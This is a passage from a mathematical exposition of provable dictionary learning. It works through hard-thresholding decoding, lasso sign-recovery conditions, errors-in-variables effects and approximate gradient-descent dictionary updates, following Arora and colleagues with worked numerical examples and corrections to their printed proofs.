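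Heavy-tailed coefficients can cause failures on this scale. If each non-zero coefficient is ±50 with probability 1/5,000 and about ±0.7 otherwise, its variance is still one, but one sample in 50 contains a coefficient of size 50. In such a sample, an overlap of only 0.01 between two atoms produces cross-talk of 0.5. About a third of all pairs of atoms overlap by at least 0.01, so the decoder reports more than 6,000 false atoms.

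These coefficients are bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian, but their variance proxy is above 130. The theorems treat the proxy as a constant, so sub-Gaussianity alone guarantees little at any particular n.

Somewhat heavier tails need not be so harmful. A variable with a Laplace distribution, for example, exceeds t in absolute value with probability exp(−t). It is not sub-Gaussian, because its moment generating function is infinite once λ reaches 1, but it belongs to the wider class of sub-exponential variables, for which the generating-function bound has to hold only for small λ. The maximum of m such variables can be of order log m, compared with √(log m) for sub-Gaussian variables. An exercise in Rigollet and Hütter shows that weighted sums of independent sub-exponential variables still have a Gaussian-type tail for moderate deviations, and that this range is wider when no single weight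 dominates. This averaging helps limit cross-talk that comes from many small overlaps.

### Pairwise and joint independence

The model of Arora and colleagues assumes only that the coefficients are pairwise independent. This is enough to compute the variance of cross-talk, which involves only two coefficients at a time, but not the moment generating function, which involves all of them at once. When Arora and colleagues prove that thresholding works, they treat Z_i as a sum of independent sub-Gaussian variables, which is a stronger assumption than their model makes.

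The gap is real. If we flip seven fair coins, record each as +1 or −1, and multiply the results within every non-empty subset, we get 127 signs, any two of which are independent. With probability 1/128, all seven coins show +1, and then all 127 signs are +1. Otherwise, the signs add up to −1.

If these signs are the coefficients of 127 active spikes, each coefficient has mean zero, variance one and magnitude one, so the model's conditions on the non-zero values hold. The cross-talk at the Hadamard atom with equal coordinates also has the same variance as it would with jointly independent signs. But it equals 1.27 with probability 1/128, compared with 2⁻¹²⁷ under joint independence.

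Assuming joint independence easily repairs the argument, and a footnote in Arora and colleagues suggests that casual readers think of the coordinates as independent. A weaker assumption also works, namely that the signs are jointly independent fair coin flips given the support and the magnitudes. Cross-talk then has variance proxy Σ w_j²|x∗_j|², however the magnitudes depend on one another, so the magnitudes only have to be small enough to control this sum.

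### Averages over samples

The same ideas apply to the dictionary update, which averages a correction over p samples. The proofs have to show that this average is close to its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for this, applies the weighted-sum bound to bounded variables. It ignores their variance, so it is loose for sparse codes. Bandeira and colleagues illustrate this with a variable that is usually zero and occasionally ±1.

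Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. For p independent mean-zero variables with variance V and absolute value at most R,

P(|average| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−pt²/(2V + 2Rt/3)).

For small t, the first term in the denominator dominates and the tail is that of a Gaussian with the correct variance. For large t, the second term dominates and the tail falls only exponentially. With k = 100 and m = 20,000, a given atom is active in 0.5% of samples, so a ±1 coefficient has V = 0.005 when zeros are included. Over a million samples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average coefficient within 0.0033 of zero with 99% confidence, and Bernstein's bounds it within 0.00023.

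The vector version of Bernstein's inequality bounds the length of an average of random vectors, such as the correction to one atom. The matrix version bounds the spectral norm of an average of random matrices, such as the correction to the whole dictionary. In the matrix version, the norm of an expected matrix square replaces the scalar variance, and the probability bound gains a factor equal to the matrix dimension, which adds a logarithm of the dimension to the required deviation. *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (2016) stresses that the matrices must be independent of one another, but the entries within each matrix need not be. This suits dictionary learning, where all entries of a correction depend on the same sample. *Applied Random Matrix Theory* (2026) calls matrix Bernstein the most important result of its kind, and *Random Matrices, Intrinsic Freeness, and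 Sharp Non-Asymptotic Inequalities* (2025) surveys sharper alternatives.

Arora and colleagues use both versions, with two adjustments. Bernstein's inequality is still not tight for variables that are mostly zero, so when they bound the correction to one atom, they first consider only the samples in which that atom is active. The inequality also requires a fixed limit R, which Gaussian coefficients do not have. Arora and colleagues therefore exclude the rare samples whose corrections exceed a large limit. Since the corrections are products of sub-Gaussian variables, these samples contribute less to the expected value than any fixed power of 1/n. With heavy-tailed coefficients, they could contribute a substantial part of it.

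## Recovering signs and supports by thresholding

An alternating algorithm decodes every sample with a dictionary that is still partly wrong. Arora and colleagues use a very simple decoder for this. They take the inner product of the sample with each estimated atom and apply hard thresholding, which keeps the entries whose magnitude reaches C/2 and sets the rest to zero:

x = threshold_{C/2}(Aᵀy).

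C is the smallest magnitude a non-zero coefficient can have. Arora and colleagues avoid convex minimisation here because its solution has no closed form in terms of the dictionary, which makes it hard to analyse when the dictionary contains errors. Thresholding can recover the signed support exactly, but the values that survive are approximate and take further iterations to correct.

### Proof for a fixed support

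Lemma 23 of Arora and colleagues shows that thresholding recovers the correct signed support of one sample with high probability, given an estimate A that is δ-close to A∗ and whose atoms have already been relabelled and flipped to match. The lemma assumes that μ0 ≤ 1/(2k), k is at least of order log m, and δ is at most a small multiple of 1/√(log m). The proof treats the atom's own signal and the cross-talk Z_i separately.

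Since ⟨A_i, A∗_i⟩ is at least 1 − δ²/2, an active atom's own signal has magnitude at least (1 − δ²/2)C, while an inactive atom's is zero.

For the cross-talk, fix the support and let R be the set of active atoms other than i. If the coefficients are jointly independent, the variance of Z_i is

V_i = Σ_{j∈R} ⟨A_i, A∗_j⟩².

Each overlap in this sum has one part that exists even between the true atoms and another that comes from the error in the estimate:

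⟨A_i, A∗_j⟩ = ⟨A∗_i, A∗_j⟩ + ⟨A_i − A∗_i, A∗_j⟩.

Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², and the first part is at most μ/√n in size,

V_i ≤ 2kμ²/n + 2 Σ_{j∈R} ⟨A_i − A∗_i, A∗_j⟩².

The printed proof omits the factor 1/n from its first term, which it gives as 2μ²k. For the dictionary of spikes and Hadamard atoms with k = 50, this term would be 100 instead of 0.01, and the argument would fail. Rambhatla and colleagues repeat the proof with the correct factor.

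The remaining sum is the squared length of the vector (A∗_R)ᵀ(A_i − A∗_i), where A∗_R contains only the atoms in R. It is at most ‖A∗_R‖²δ². Gershgorin's circle theorem bounds this norm. Every eigenvalue of a matrix lies within some distance of a diagonal entry, and that distance is at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the same row. The matrix of inner products between the atoms in R has ones on its diagonal and at most k − 1 other entries per row, each no larger than μ0. Its largest eigenvalue, which equals ‖A∗_R‖², is therefore at most 1 + kμ0 ≤ 3/2. With μ0 ≤ 1/(2k), this gives

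V_i ≤ 2kμ²/n + 3δ² ≤ 1/(2k) + 3δ².

If the coefficients have variance proxy σ², the tail and union bounds from the previous section give

P(|Z_i| > C/4 for some i) ≤ 2m exp(−C²/(32σ²V)),

where V is an upper bound on every V_i. This probability is small only if V is at most a small multiple of 1/log m. Both terms in the bound on V_i have to meet that requirement. The term 1/(2k) meets it if k is at least of order log m, and 3δ² meets it if δ is at most of order 1/√(log m).

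When all the cross-talk is below C/4 in magnitude, so is the inner product at each inactive atom. At an active atom, the inner product has the same sign as the coefficient and magnitude at least (3/4 − δ²/2)C, which exceeds C/2 if δ² < 1/2. A threshold of C/2 therefore separates active atoms from inactive ones. Gaussian noise in the sample adds another Gaussian term to each inner product, so weak noise only narrows the margin.

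### The conditions on k and δ

The lower limit on k is needed, even though sparser codes should be easier to decode, because μ0 ≤ 1/(2k) is a weak condition for small k. The three atoms in the plane satisfy it for k = 1, but the sample a₂ has an inner product of 1/2 with both of the other atoms, so thresholding with C = 1 selects all three. When k is at least of order log m, the condition requires a smaller coherence. The main theorem of Arora and colleagues makes the stronger assumption that kμ0 is at most a small multiple of 1/log n. The first term, 2(kμ0)²/k, is then small for every k, so the lower limit is unnecessary.

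The main theorem takes δ to be of order 1/log n, which is stricter than the lemma requires. With δ of order 1/√(log m), the failure probability is a fixed power of 1/m. With the stricter limit, it falls faster than any power of 1/n, so samples with wrong supports have a negligible effect on the average that updates the dictionary.

Rambhatla and colleagues give the failure probability as 2m exp(−C²/O(δ²)). This formula omits the term 2kμ²/n, so it holds only while the dictionary error dominates. For an exact dictionary the formula gives zero, even though the atoms still interfere and unbounded coefficients occasionally push that interference over the threshold.

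The constants make the bound restrictive. For the spikes and Hadamard atoms in 10,000 dimensions, with coefficients of ±1, k = 5 and a failure probability of 1%, it requires V ≤ 0.0021. This limits δ to about 0.019, or an error of about one degree in each atom. Much of this restriction comes from the proof. Using the whole margin of C/2 and adding the two parts of the cross-talk as lengths, without the factor of 2, raises the limit on δ to about 0.067, or nearly four degrees.

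### An atom tilted towards another

The worst case for δ is an error that points straight at another atom. Suppose that A∗_i and A∗_j are orthogonal and that the estimate of atom i is tilted by an angle θ towards atom j:

A_i = cos θ A∗_i + sin θ A∗_j.

If a sample contains only atom j, with coefficient x_j, its inner product with A_i is x_j sin θ. Thresholding then wrongly includes atom i in the support if |x_j| sin θ is at least C/2.

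The tilt can also hide an atom. If atom i is active with coefficient 1 and atom j with coefficient −X, the inner product with A_i is cos θ − X sin θ, which drops below 1/2 at a slightly smaller angle. For C = 1:

| Size of atom j's coefficient | False detection of atom i from | Atom i missed from | δ at the false detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 24.3° | 0.52 |
| 2 | 14.5° | 13.6° | 0.25 |
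| 3 | 9.6° | 9.3° | 0.17 |
| 5 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 0.10 |

With X = 3 and a tilt of 27.5 degrees or more, atom i even reappears with the wrong sign.

Strictly, the model of Arora and colleagues allows only the first row when C = 1, because coefficients with variance one and magnitude at least one must all be ±1. The other rows are rescaled versions of models with a smaller C. The tolerated error is roughly C/(2|x_j|), so it depends only on the ratio of the large coefficient x_j to C.

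The cross-talk here does not average out over many atoms, because a single coefficient produces all of it. If that coefficient has a Gaussian tail, the probability of a false detection stays below 1/m only if δ is at most of order C/√(log m). The limit on δ in Lemma 23 therefore has the right order for errors of this kind.

Most errors are less harmful. Suppose the estimate is off by 30 degrees in a random direction in 10,000 dimensions, and 100 atoms are active with coefficients of ±1. The error adds cross-talk of only about 0.05, because it overlaps very little with any one active atom.

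### Supports larger than √n

The condition μ0 ≤ 1/(2k) limits Lemma 23 to k of order at most √n/μ. Lemma 24 of the same paper allows k up to order n/log n, with the same limit on δ, if the support is a uniformly random set of k atoms and μ0 < 1/log² n.

Random supports help because they make the variance of the cross-talk of order k/n on average, by the same spectral-norm argument as for exact atoms. If k is at most a small multiple of n/log n, that variance is at most a small multiple of 1/log n, as the tail bound requires.

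An unlucky support could still produce a much larger variance. To rule this out, Arora and colleagues bound each squared overlap by a small multiple of 1/log m and apply a Chernoff bound, which limits the sum of many independent bounded terms. But with terms that large, a Chernoff bound leaves a constant probability of failure. Splitting the overlaps as in Lemma 23 fixes this. The squared overlaps between true atoms are below 1/log⁴ n, small enough for the Chernoff bound to work. The parts due to the dictionary error add up to at most ‖A∗‖²δ² for any support, which is of order δ² because the paper assumes that m is at most a constant multiple of n.

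Elsewhere in the paper, Arora and colleagues remark that the decoding rule fails for k > √n/(μ log n). This contradicts Lemma 24 if it applies to all settings, but not if it concerns guarantees for every code that the general model allows. With the spikes and Hadamard atoms, 50 active spikes with coefficient +1 produce cross-talk of 0.5 at the Hadamard atom whose coordinates are all equal, so thresholding with C = 1 falsely reports that atom. Some codes therefore fail once k reaches C√n/(2μ), which is 50 here. Such alignments are extremely rare if the signs are independent coin flips, but the general model requires only pairwise independence, which allows them to occur much more often.

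With jointly independent coefficients, thresholding can exceed the √n limit even for a fixed support. The norm ‖A∗_R‖ is never larger than ‖A∗‖, so the Gershgorin step is unnecessary and

V_i ≤ 2kμ²/n + 2‖A∗‖²δ².

This is small enough for k up to order n/(μ² log m). Random supports are therefore essential only when μ is large. An atom may then overlap strongly with a few others, but a random support is unlikely to include many of them. The main theorem still keeps the √n limit because the proofs for the dictionary update and the starting dictionary also rely on it.

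### Coefficients near zero

Arora and colleagues note that sparse recovery with an incoherent dictionary is much easier when the non-zero coefficients do not vary widely in size, because a single pass is then enough.

Suppose that some active coefficients are smaller than C in magnitude, while the cross-talk stays below C/4. Coefficients above 3C/4 in magnitude survive with the correct sign, those below C/4 become zero, and the outcome for those in between depends on the cross-talk. Inactive atoms stay below the threshold as before, so the recovered support may omit atoms with weak coefficients but includes no inactive ones.

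Missing even one non-zero coefficient in a sample is a failure for a learner that needs complete supports. If the non-zero coefficients are standard Gaussian, as in the Bernoulli–Gaussian model, about 20% of them have magnitude below 0.25. Even without cross-talk, a threshold of 0.25 therefore finds the complete support of a sample with ten active atoms only about 11% of the time. Raising this to 99% would require a threshold of about 0.0013, and the cross-talk would have to be smaller still. This explains why Rambhatla and colleagues, who suggest that C need not be a strict minimum, ask that values below it be exponentially rare.

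When the dictionary is known exactly and there is no noise, convex minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every non-zero coefficient, however small, under the classical coherence condition. Thresholding still needs a minimum coefficient magnitude because it never subtracts the contributions of the other active atoms.

### The sign condition for the lasso

The lasso is a decoder that does account for these contributions. It minimises

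½‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, gives conditions for the lasso to recover the signed support. Let A_S contain the active atoms, let s be the vector of their signs, and let G = A_SᵀA_S be the matrix of their inner products. With an exact dictionary and no noise, a lasso solution with the right signed support has coefficients x∗_S − λG⁻¹s and leaves the residual λA_SG⁻¹s. Two conditions make this the solution:

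- The shrinkage λG⁻¹s does not reduce any active coefficient to zero or reverse its sign.
- Every inactive atom j satisfies |⟨A_j, A_SG⁻¹s⟩| ≤ 1, so its inner product with the residual is at most λ.

(Wainwright prints the first condition only as a requirement that no active coefficient becomes zero, which would also allow reversed signs.)

Statisticians call the second condition, with a bound strictly below 1, the irrepresentable condition. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) describes it as sufficient and essentially necessary for the lasso to select only active variables. In terms of coherence, the left-hand side is at most kμ0/(1 − (k − 1)μ0), which is below 1 exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ0)/2. The classical condition for sparse codes therefore also guarantees correct signs if λ is small enough.

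The second condition depends on the signs of the coefficients but not on their sizes. In the plane, the code (1, 3, 0) gives a sample whose inner product with the inactive atom a₃ is 1, so thresholding with C = 1 wrongly includes a₃ in the support. For the same code, the left-hand side of the lasso condition is zero at a₃, and the lasso recovers the correct signed support for any λ below 1.5. For the code (1, −1, 0), which has a sparser equivalent, the left-hand side is 2, and the lasso fails for every λ.

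With noise, the active coefficients must again exceed a minimum magnitude. Translated to unit-norm atoms, Wainwright's result for a fixed dictionary requires λ to be large compared with the noise level times √(log(m − k)), so that noise does not give inactive atoms nonzero coefficients. The smallest active coefficient must be large compared with λ times the largest absolute row sum of G⁻¹.

For dictionaries with independent Gaussian entries, Wainwright finds a sharp transition at n = 2k log(m − k) + k + 1. With 20,000 atoms in 10,000 dimensions, the transition is at k ≈ 480, whereas the sub-Gaussian bound guaranteed that thresholding works up to k = 82, given exact atoms and ±1 coefficients. These numbers are only loosely comparable, because the transition is an asymptotic result for large dimensions and the 82 comes from a conservative bound at this size.

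*Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that when the irrepresentable condition fails, the lasso can still select the important variables with high probability under weaker conditions. It also selects a limited number of false variables, but their coefficients are very small.

### Errors in the dictionary as errors in variables

All these lasso results assume that the decoder knows the dictionary exactly. If it uses an estimate A instead, the sample becomes

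y = Ax∗ + (A∗ − A)x∗.

The last term acts as noise, but it grows with the coefficients and depends on which atoms are active. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem, because the errors affect the explanatory variables (here the atoms) as well as the response. Rambhatla and colleagues point out that running a sparse decoder after learning the dictionary does not solve the problem, because any remaining error in the dictionary makes the support harder to recover. When that error is not negligible, existing guarantees bound only the overall distance to the true code.

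The tilted atom shows how this affects the lasso. Suppose again that A_i leans towards atom j by an angle θ, and that the estimate of atom j is exact. If a sample contains only atom j, the lasso makes no false detection at any angle below 90 degrees, because atom j already explains the sample. The trouble arises when the sample contains only atom i, with coefficient X > 0. The tilted estimate cannot reproduce the sample alone, but it can if atom j joins in with a negative coefficient to cancel the tilt. To keep atom j out, the penalty must satisfy

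λ ≥ X sin θ cos θ/(1 + sin θ).

At 10 degrees and X = 3, λ must be at least 0.44. The lasso then removes any atom that appears alone with a coefficient below 0.44. With an exact dictionary and no noise, a smaller λ would fix this, but here it gives atom j a nonzero coefficient again. Thresholding decodes the same sample correctly because the sample's inner product with atom j is zero. In this example, thresholding makes mistakes when an inactive atom has an error, whereas the lasso's mistakes come from errors in active atoms.

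Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen (2012), in *Measurement Error in Lasso*, study the general problem for random Gaussian errors. The noise that λ must exceed now includes the product of the errors and the true coefficients, so λ must rise with the errors. The smallest coefficient that the lasso is certain to detect rises too. In large samples, correct signs also require a condition on the covariances of the variables and their errors. It holds if the active variables are uncorrelated with the inactive ones and their errors are likewise uncorrelated, which Sørensen and colleagues consider unlikely in most applications. It also holds if the errors have the same correlation structure as the variables.

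They then analyse a corrected lasso that subtracts the expected contribution of the errors from the squared error. In large samples, it recovers signs under conditions very similar to those for exact measurements. In their experiments, it selected fewer false variables than the ordinary lasso while selecting true ones at a similar rate. *CoCoLasso for High-dimensional Error-in-variables Regression* (2015) proves signed-support recovery for another corrected lasso, again requiring nonzero coefficients to have a minimum magnitude proportional to λ.

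The correction that Sørensen and colleagues analyse uses the covariance of the errors, which a dictionary learner does not know. But the learner has thousands of samples that share the same atoms. If thresholding finds the right signed supports for nearly all of these samples, the learner can use them to reduce the errors in the dictionary itself.

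## Updating the dictionary as approximate gradient descent

After thresholding, the learner knows which atoms are active in nearly every sample and with which signs, but its coefficients are only approximate. If it knew them exactly, correcting the atoms would be easy. The reconstruction error at the true codes,

f(A) = E‖y − Ax∗‖²,

is a convex function of the dictionary, and without noise it is zero at A∗. Given the support, the coefficients have mean zero and variance one and are pairwise independent, so the product of two different coefficients averages to zero. The gradient of f with respect to atom i is therefore

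2q_i(A_i − A∗_i),

where q_i is the probability that atom i is active. A step against this gradient moves the estimate straight towards the true atom, and a step of size 1/(2q_i) lands exactly on it.

The learner cannot compute this gradient because f depends on the unknown codes. Arora and colleagues still analyse the alternating algorithm as descent on f, in a direction that approximates the gradient. In stochastic gradient descent, the approximate directions average to the gradient of a known function. Here even the average direction differs slightly from the gradient of f, and this bias limits how close the algorithm gets to A∗.

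### A condition on the direction

Let z be the current estimate of an atom, z∗ the true atom, and z_next = z − ηg the estimate after one step. The direction g is (α, β, ε)-correlated with z∗ if

⟨g, z − z∗⟩ ≥ α‖z − z∗‖² + β‖g‖² − ε.

The α term requires g to point away from z∗, and more strongly the further z is from z∗. The β term limits the length of g so that the step doesn't overshoot, and ε is the bias. The gradient of f satisfies the condition with α = q_i, β = 1/(4q_i) and ε = 0. The condition constrains only g, not the shape of an objective function, so it can be used with any decoding rule.

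To see that such a direction makes progress, expand the squared error after one step:

‖z_next − z∗‖² = ‖z − z∗‖² − 2η⟨g, z − z∗⟩ + η²‖g‖².

Applying the condition to the inner product gives

‖z_next − z∗‖² ≤ (1 − 2αη)‖z − z∗‖² − η(2β − η)‖g‖² + 2ηε.

If η is at most 2β, the middle term cannot be positive, so we can drop it:

‖z_next − z∗‖² ≤ (1 − 2αη)‖z − z∗‖² + 2ηε.

Each step removes a fixed fraction of the squared error and adds at most 2ηε. Over many steps the additions form a geometric series with a sum of at most ε/α, so after s steps

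‖zˢ − z∗‖² ≤ (1 − 2αη)ˢ‖z⁰ − z∗‖² + ε/α.

The remaining distance, √(ε/α), is the systematic error. Reducing the step size η does not reduce this bound, because η cancels. But if ε stays below (α/2)‖z − z∗‖² at every step, the bias shrinks along with the error. Each step then multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − αη, so the error converges to zero.

### Multiplying the residual by signs

The main algorithm of Arora and colleagues decodes each sample by thresholding and computes the direction for atom i as an average over p samples:

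ĝ_i = average of (Ax − y) sgn(x_i),

where sgn is +1, −1 or 0. Earlier, an estimate of a₁ that was 10 degrees off turned the sample 2a₁ into a coefficient of 1.97. The ordinary gradient multiplies the residual by 1.97, whereas this rule multiplies it by 1. Using signs simplifies the analysis because the signs are exactly right in nearly every sample, while the coefficients contain cross-talk.

The printed algorithm has y − Ax where it should have Ax − y, and this would move the atoms away from the true dictionary. The paper's formula for the average direction holds only with Ax − y, and *Provably Accurate Double-Sparse Coding* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2017) restates the rule with that sign.

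### The average direction

Lemma 11 of Arora and colleagues calculates g_i, the expected value of ĝ_i, in three steps.

First, replace the estimated signs with the true ones. Samples with a wrong signed support are so rare that this changes the average by less than any fixed power of 1/n. In the other samples, the decoded coefficients on the support S are A_SᵀA∗x∗, so the residual is

Ax − y = (A_SA_Sᵀ − I)A∗x∗.

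The next step is to average over the coefficients with the support fixed. The product x∗_j sgn(x∗_i) averages to zero for any other active atom j, and for atom i it averages to p_i, the mean magnitude of that atom's coefficient when it is active. This leaves p_i(A_SA_Sᵀ − I)A∗_i. Pairwise independence is enough for this step, whereas the proof for thresholding needed a stronger assumption.

Finally, average over the supports that contain i. If q_ij is the probability that atoms i and j are both active, the result is

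g_i = p_iq_i(λ_iA_i − A∗_i + e_i),

where λ_i = ⟨A_i, A∗_i⟩ and

e_i = Σ_{j≠i} (q_ij/q_i)⟨A_j, A∗_i⟩A_j.

The term λ_iA_i − A∗_i moves the estimate towards the true atom. If A_i has unit length, this term is the negative of the component of A∗_i perpendicular to A_i, so a step in the opposite direction turns A_i towards A∗_i.

The vector e_i comes from cross-talk and remains even if every atom is already correct. Suppose that a and b are two exactly known atoms with an overlap of 0.01. For the sample a + b, both decoded coefficients are 1.01 and the residual is 0.01a + 0.01b. For a − b, the coefficients are 0.99 and −0.99, and the residual is −0.01a + 0.01b. The coefficient of a is positive in both samples, so the average direction for a is 0.01b. The update therefore moves the exact estimate of a slightly away from b.

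To bound e_i, note that q_ij/q_i is of order k/m and that the matrix with the other estimated atoms as its columns has a squared spectral norm of order m/n. Therefore

‖e_i‖ ≤ O(k/m) × O(m/n) = O(k/n).

It remains to check that g_i satisfies the condition. Let d = A_i − A∗_i. Then λ_iA_i − A∗_i = d + ⟨d, A∗_i⟩A_i, and its inner product with d is at least (1 − ‖d‖)‖d‖². The direction is therefore correlated with the true atom, with α of order k/m, β of order m/k and ε of order k³/(mn²). (Arora and colleagues instead treat (1 − λ_i)A_i as a small error. For an atom of the wrong length it can be as large as d, but it then points the right way, so their conclusion holds.)

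The step size η must be of order m/k, since an atom is active in only a fraction k/m of samples. With unlimited samples at each step, Theorem 14 then gives

‖Aˢ_i − A∗_i‖² ≤ (1 − τ)ˢ‖A⁰_i − A∗_i‖² + O(k²/n²)

for some τ between 0 and 1/2, provided that the starting dictionary is close enough for thresholding to work. The error in each atom therefore falls geometrically until it is of order k/n.

For some dictionaries this floor is harmless. Both examples below use n = 10,000, k = 20, coefficients of ±1 and uniformly random supports. In the dictionary of spikes and Hadamard atoms, the parts of e_i add up to a multiple of the atom itself. The average update then has a fixed point at which every atom has the right direction but is 0.05% too short, so rescaling would remove the error. In a random dictionary with 20,000 atoms, the parts don't add up this way. There e_i has a length of about 0.0023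 and leaves each atom's direction off by roughly 0.08 degrees.

### Atoms that appear rarely

Because of the factor p_iq_i in Lemma 11, the estimates of rare atoms improve slowly. If one atom appears a hundred times less often than the others, its estimate moves about a hundred times more slowly, and a step size large enough to correct for this would overshoot for the rest. Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all atoms appear with similar frequency.

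*Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* (2023) drops this assumption and gives what appears to be the first convergence theorem that allows different frequencies. The theorem covers two widely used algorithms, online dictionary learning and the method of optimal directions, which refits the whole dictionary by least squares at each step.

### Why the spectral norm needs its own proof

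The bound on e_i requires the estimated dictionary, as well as the true one, to have a spectral norm of order √(m/n). Small errors in individual atoms can add up and violate this requirement. For the spikes and Hadamard atoms, an error of 0.1 shared by all 20,000 atoms raises ‖A‖² from 2 to about 200. With k = 20, the bound on e_i rises to about 0.2, twice the error that the update is meant to correct. If the shared direction is a true atom, the actual length of e_i for that atom is also about 0.2.

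Arora and colleagues therefore prove in Lemma 17 that if ‖A − A∗‖ ≤ 2‖A∗‖ before a step, the same holds afterwards. Applying the formula for g_i to all atoms at once gives

A_next − A∗ = (A − A∗)D + ηU − ηV,

apart from a negligible term. D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − ηp_iq_i, the columns of U are p_iq_i(1 − λ_i)A_i, and the columns of V are p_iq_ie_i. Multiplying by D reduces the norm of A − A∗ by a fraction of order ηk/m. The norms of U and V are much smaller than (k/m)‖A∗‖, so they cannot undo this reduction.

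The bound on V holds only if k is well below √n, which is one reason for the sparsity limit in the main theorem. The bound uses the sum of the squared entries of a matrix of overlaps, which can greatly exceed its squared spectral norm. If all pairs of atoms are equally likely to appear together, one can bound the spectral norm directly, and the argument works for k up to a small fraction of n. This fits a remark by Arora and colleagues that the update makes progress for k almost as large as n if the signed supports are correct.

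### The floor with a limited number of samples

A real algorithm has to average over a finite number of samples. Theorem 9 uses p of order mk fresh samples at each step, up to logarithmic factors, and gives

E‖Aˢ_i − A∗_i‖² ≤ (1 − τ)ˢ‖A⁰_i − A∗_i‖² + O(k/n).

The floor on the error is now of order √(k/n) instead of k/n.

Each atom is active in about k² of mk samples. Arora and colleagues bound the mean squared length of the residual in these samples by order k²δ² + k³/n. Averaging divides this bound by k², leaving δ² + k/n. Extra logarithmic factors in p make the first term small compared with δ², so it does not stop the error from shrinking. The second term remains even when the dictionary is exact, because the thresholded coefficients still contain cross-talk.

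The recursion is easy to follow for n = 10,000 and k = 20. The constants here are chosen for illustration: a starting error of 0.1, τ = 0.25, and floors of exactly k/n = 0.002 and √(k/n) = 0.045. At each step,

next squared error = 0.75 × squared error + 0.25 × floor².

| Steps | Error with unlimited samples | Error with order mk fresh samples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
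| 10 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.045 |
| 40 | 0.002 | 0.045 |

An error of 0.045 corresponds to an angle of about 2.6 degrees, and 0.002 to about 0.1 degrees. With limited samples, most of the improvement comes in the first ten steps. The example shows how the recursion behaves but does not apply the theorem, whose sparsity condition probably excludes k = 20 at this n.

The floor of √(k/n) is also pessimistic. When the dictionary of spikes and Hadamard atoms is known exactly, with k = 20 and coefficients of ±1, the mean squared length of the residual is about 0.02, whereas k³/n is 0.8. Averaging over 400 samples gives a sampling error of about 0.007, rather than the 0.045 that k³/n would give. Without noise, Nguyen and colleagues later reduced the number of samples the same algorithm needs per step from order mk to order m, up to logarithmic factors.

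Noise raises this number considerably. If each coordinate of a sample has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the analysis by Nguyen and colleagues requires

p of order m + σ²mn²/k.

For n = 10,000, m = 20,000, k = 20 and σ = 0.01, the first term is 20,000 and the second is ten million, even though the noise in a sample has a length of only about 1 and the signal has a length of about 4.5. If each atom has at most r non-zero entries in some known basis, their own algorithm can use this sparsity to replace n² with nr, but it has to start with the positions of those entries already correct.

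The same descent argument works when parts of the samples are missing. Nguyen, Soni and Hegde (2018), in *On Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries from Incomplete Samples*, assume that the learner sees each coordinate independently with probability ρ. They need on the order of mk/ρ⁴ samples, so seeing half of the coordinates requires 16 times as many samples as seeing all of them. The atoms must also be spread over many coordinates, so that the observed part of the dictionary remains incoherent. This excludes atoms concentrated on a single coordinate, which would be hidden whenever that coordinate was missing.

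### The Olshausen–Field update

The update of Olshausen and Field multiplies the residual by the coefficients themselves. Arora and colleagues analyse a version that computes the coefficients by thresholding and uses the average of (Ax − y)xᵀ over samples as the update direction. The component of the update towards the true atom is nearly the same, but cross-talk now affects both the residual and the coefficients, which makes the error terms quadratic. Bounding these terms requires the further assumption that any three atoms appear together with probability at most of order k³/m³.

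Theorem 12 bounds the total squared error over all atoms:

Σ_i‖Aˢ_i − A∗_i‖² ≤ (1 − τ)ˢ Σ_i‖A⁰_i − A∗_i‖² + O(mk²/n²).

The typical error per atom is again of order k/n, but individual atoms could have much larger errors. With n = 10,000, m = 20,000, k = 20 and a constant of one, the bound would permit an error of 0.28 in a single atom if all the others were exact.

The algorithm enforces the spectral-norm bound after each step because the proof does not show that the update preserves it. It replaces the updated dictionary with the nearest one whose atoms are all close to their starting estimates and whose spectral norm is at most 2‖A∗‖. Such dictionaries form a convex set that contains A∗, so the replacement never increases the total squared error. The replacement requires solving a convex optimisation problem at every step and knowing ‖A∗‖ approximately. Arora and colleagues suggest that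 it may be necessary only for the proof.

### Removing the systematic error by projection

In the example with two exactly known atoms, the bias for a arose because a contributed to the decoded coefficient of b. Arora and colleagues remove this contribution with a different decoding matrix for each atom they update. When they update atom i, they leave A_i unchanged and subtract from every other atom its component along A_i:

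B_j = A_j − (⟨A_j, A_i⟩/‖A_i‖²)A_i.

They use these projected atoms to decode the sample and compute the residual, but take the sign of x_i from the ordinary decoding. In the example, b becomes b − 0.01a. The residuals for a + b and a − b are then exact opposites, so they cancel and the estimate of a does not change.

In the general formula, e_i becomes

e_i = Σ_{j≠i} (q_ij/q_i)⟨B_j, A∗_i⟩B_j.

Since B_j is orthogonal to A_i, the inner product ⟨B_j, A∗_i⟩ equals ⟨B_j, A∗_i − A_i⟩. The length of e_i is therefore at most O(k/n)‖A_i − A∗_i‖, so the bias shrinks in proportion to the error and the floor of order k/n disappears. Only the effect of samples with wrong supports remains. Theorem 13 shows that the error in each atom falls geometrically until it is smaller than any fixed power of 1/n. With the constants from the table, the error would be about 0.0003 after 40 steps.

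This rule decodes each sample once for every atom, but it is not much slower. The inner product of a sample y with B_j equals ⟨A_j, y⟩ − ⟨A_j, A_i⟩⟨A_i, y⟩/‖A_i‖², so the algorithm can compute it from numbers it already has.

The proof of Theorem 13 uses exact averages. Arora and colleagues claim that a polynomial number of samples per step is enough, but they do not give the calculation, and the claim is too strong if the error must be smaller than every power of 1/n. Cross-talk among the other atoms still adds random errors to the residual. These average to zero over infinitely many samples, but averaging over p samples typically leaves an error proportional to 1/√p. A polynomial number of samples can therefore reduce the error to any chosen power of 1/n, but not below all of them. Rambhatla and colleagues avoid the systematic error differently, by refining the coefficients before each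 update.

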